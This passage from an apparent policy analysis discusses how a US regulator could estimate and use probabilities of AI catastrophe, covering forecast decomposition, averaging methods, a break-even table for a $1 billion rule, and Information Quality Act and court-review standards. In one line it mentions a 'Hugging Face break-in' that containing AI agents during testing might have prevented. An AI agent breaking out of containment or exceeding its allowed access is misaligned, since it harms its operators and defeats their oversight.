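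Breaking a forecast into steps can also change people's answers, because small underestimates at each step compound into a large one. If an attack has six steps and forecasters put each at 80% when the true chance is 90%, they get 26% overall instead of 53%.

Asking about separate routes to harm tends to have the opposite effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people usually give a higher total probability for the parts of an event than for the whole. The Delphi study may be an example. If 18 of its risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. LEAP's experts appear to have given about 16% (a quarter of their 62%) for a major AI harm event by 2031, even though 50 deaths were enough to qualify. The gap is large enough to matter even though the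 studies aren't fully comparable, since the Delphi panel also considered slow harms such as unemployment.

A single overall estimate can also be the product of several probabilities. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplies uncertain conditional probabilities to get a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that ordinary averages mislead when factors span several orders of magnitude. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an online discussion of the essay, commenters disagreed about which kind of average to use. This choice can affect the estimate more than the evidence does. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the geometric mean is 1%, while the ordinary mean, which an agency needs for estimating expected losses, is about 5%.

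Splitting an estimate into parts lets people find out what they disagree about. GovAI's reviewers could accept its count of graduates but dispute its rate of intent, and an agency could then commission research on intent. Two people who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% have no such starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor report that few people changed their minds in the persuasion tournament, even though participants were paid for persuading others, and that a follow-up traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The misuse method keeps its advantage only if the agency publishes the ranges and the reasons for them, rather than the product alone.

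Omitted routes to catastrophe are harder to correct, because reviewers tend to examine the factors they are given. An analyst can ask outsiders to suggest missing scenarios, but can't estimate the size of a risk that nobody has thought of.

### When a regulator needs the overall probability

Some rules would reduce risks beyond misuse. A requirement to contain AI agents during internal testing might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. A misuse estimate would leave out most of the benefit of that requirement, or of a rule that slowed the development of the most capable models. An agency deciding whether to prioritize AI over other dangers would also need some idea of the total risk from AI.

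A commenter on Marcus's newsletter recommends starting from the decision and working out what probability of catastrophe would change it. The table below applies this approach to a $1 billion rule. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe would kill 10% of Americans and that the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. It does not discount later deaths.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Expected US loss per year | Share the rule must prevent |
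|---|---|---|
| 10% (LEAP, rapid progress) | $420 billion | 0.2% |
| 2% (LEAP, slow progress) | $81 billion | 1.2% |
| 1% | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | $0.4 billion | Impossible |

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it matters if policymakers believe 1% instead of 0.01%, and warn that using such numbers in cost-benefit analysis could justify drastic measures. Here, the choice between those two figures determines whether the rule can pass a cost-benefit test. At 1% or above, the level of risk matters less than whether the rule would reduce it by even a few percent. None of the surveys estimates how much a specific federal rule would reduce the risk. The Delphi panel came closest by rating a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", in which the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10%.

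An agency that uses both methods should report the two results separately and not add them, because the overall probability already includes misuse. It should report the overall probability with the question's wording, its deadline and the spread of answers. The agency can also check whether the two results are compatible. GovAI's scenario with AI help implies about a 5% chance of a deliberate epidemic in five years, which fits within LEAP's 16% for all major AI harms. The upper end of GovAI's interval, 13% a year, implies about 50% in five years, which is incompatible with the LEAP forecast.

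To avoid false precision, Lohn also suggests asking experts to rate separately the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and that it won't. Whatever is left of 100% represents ignorance. One expert might assign 25% to catastrophe, 75% to no catastrophe and nothing to ignorance, while another might assign 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both answers are compatible with a 25% probability of catastrophe, but the second expert thinks almost nothing is known. A regulator might respond to the first answer by restricting AI and to the second by funding research.

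### Information quality and court review

Under the Information Quality Act of 2000 and OMB's 2002 guidelines, an agency must make influential statistical information transparent enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. For health and safety risks, the guidelines also call for a central estimate, upper and lower bounds, and an account of the main uncertainties. Outsiders could rerun most of GovAI's calculation from its published ranges. They couldn't check the details GovAI withholds as sensitive, but the guidelines let an agency withhold such material if it does especially rigorous checks and describes them. Outsiders with the raw data could also reproduce the AI Impacts median of 10%, which would confirm the surveyed researchers' answers without showing that 10% is a sound estimate of the risk.

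Executive Order 14303, from May 2025, discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. Opponents of an AI rule could cite the order against either method. An agency should therefore show how much of its estimate comes from the worst outcomes. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths would cut the average death toll in GovAI's estimate by more than half.

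Courts have generally not let private parties sue under the Information Quality Act, so the main legal risk is a challenge to the finished rule as arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts to their decision. It also held that an agency can't justify a decision just by citing substantial uncertainty. An agency that based a licensing rule on the 10% median alone would have trouble showing that connection, because the median doesn't measure the effect of licensing.

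A misuse model lets the agency explain its decision in more detail, but also gives opponents more to challenge. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court said that a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on the analysis. GovAI's three different values for science graduates' operational success would be an obvious target. The agency would have to correct these values before publishing and answer significant criticisms of the rest of the model.

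Judges don't require certainty, and in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) the Supreme Court told them to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But an agency can't safely treat an uncertain benefit as zero. In 2008 an appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards partly because the regulator had put no value on lower carbon emissions, even though published estimates varied widely and none supported zero. The case for counting a reduction in misalignment risk as a benefit is weaker, because some superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI very close to zero. An agency could probably leave the dollar value blank if it explained why, described the evidence and reported what a rule would have to achieve at several probabilities.
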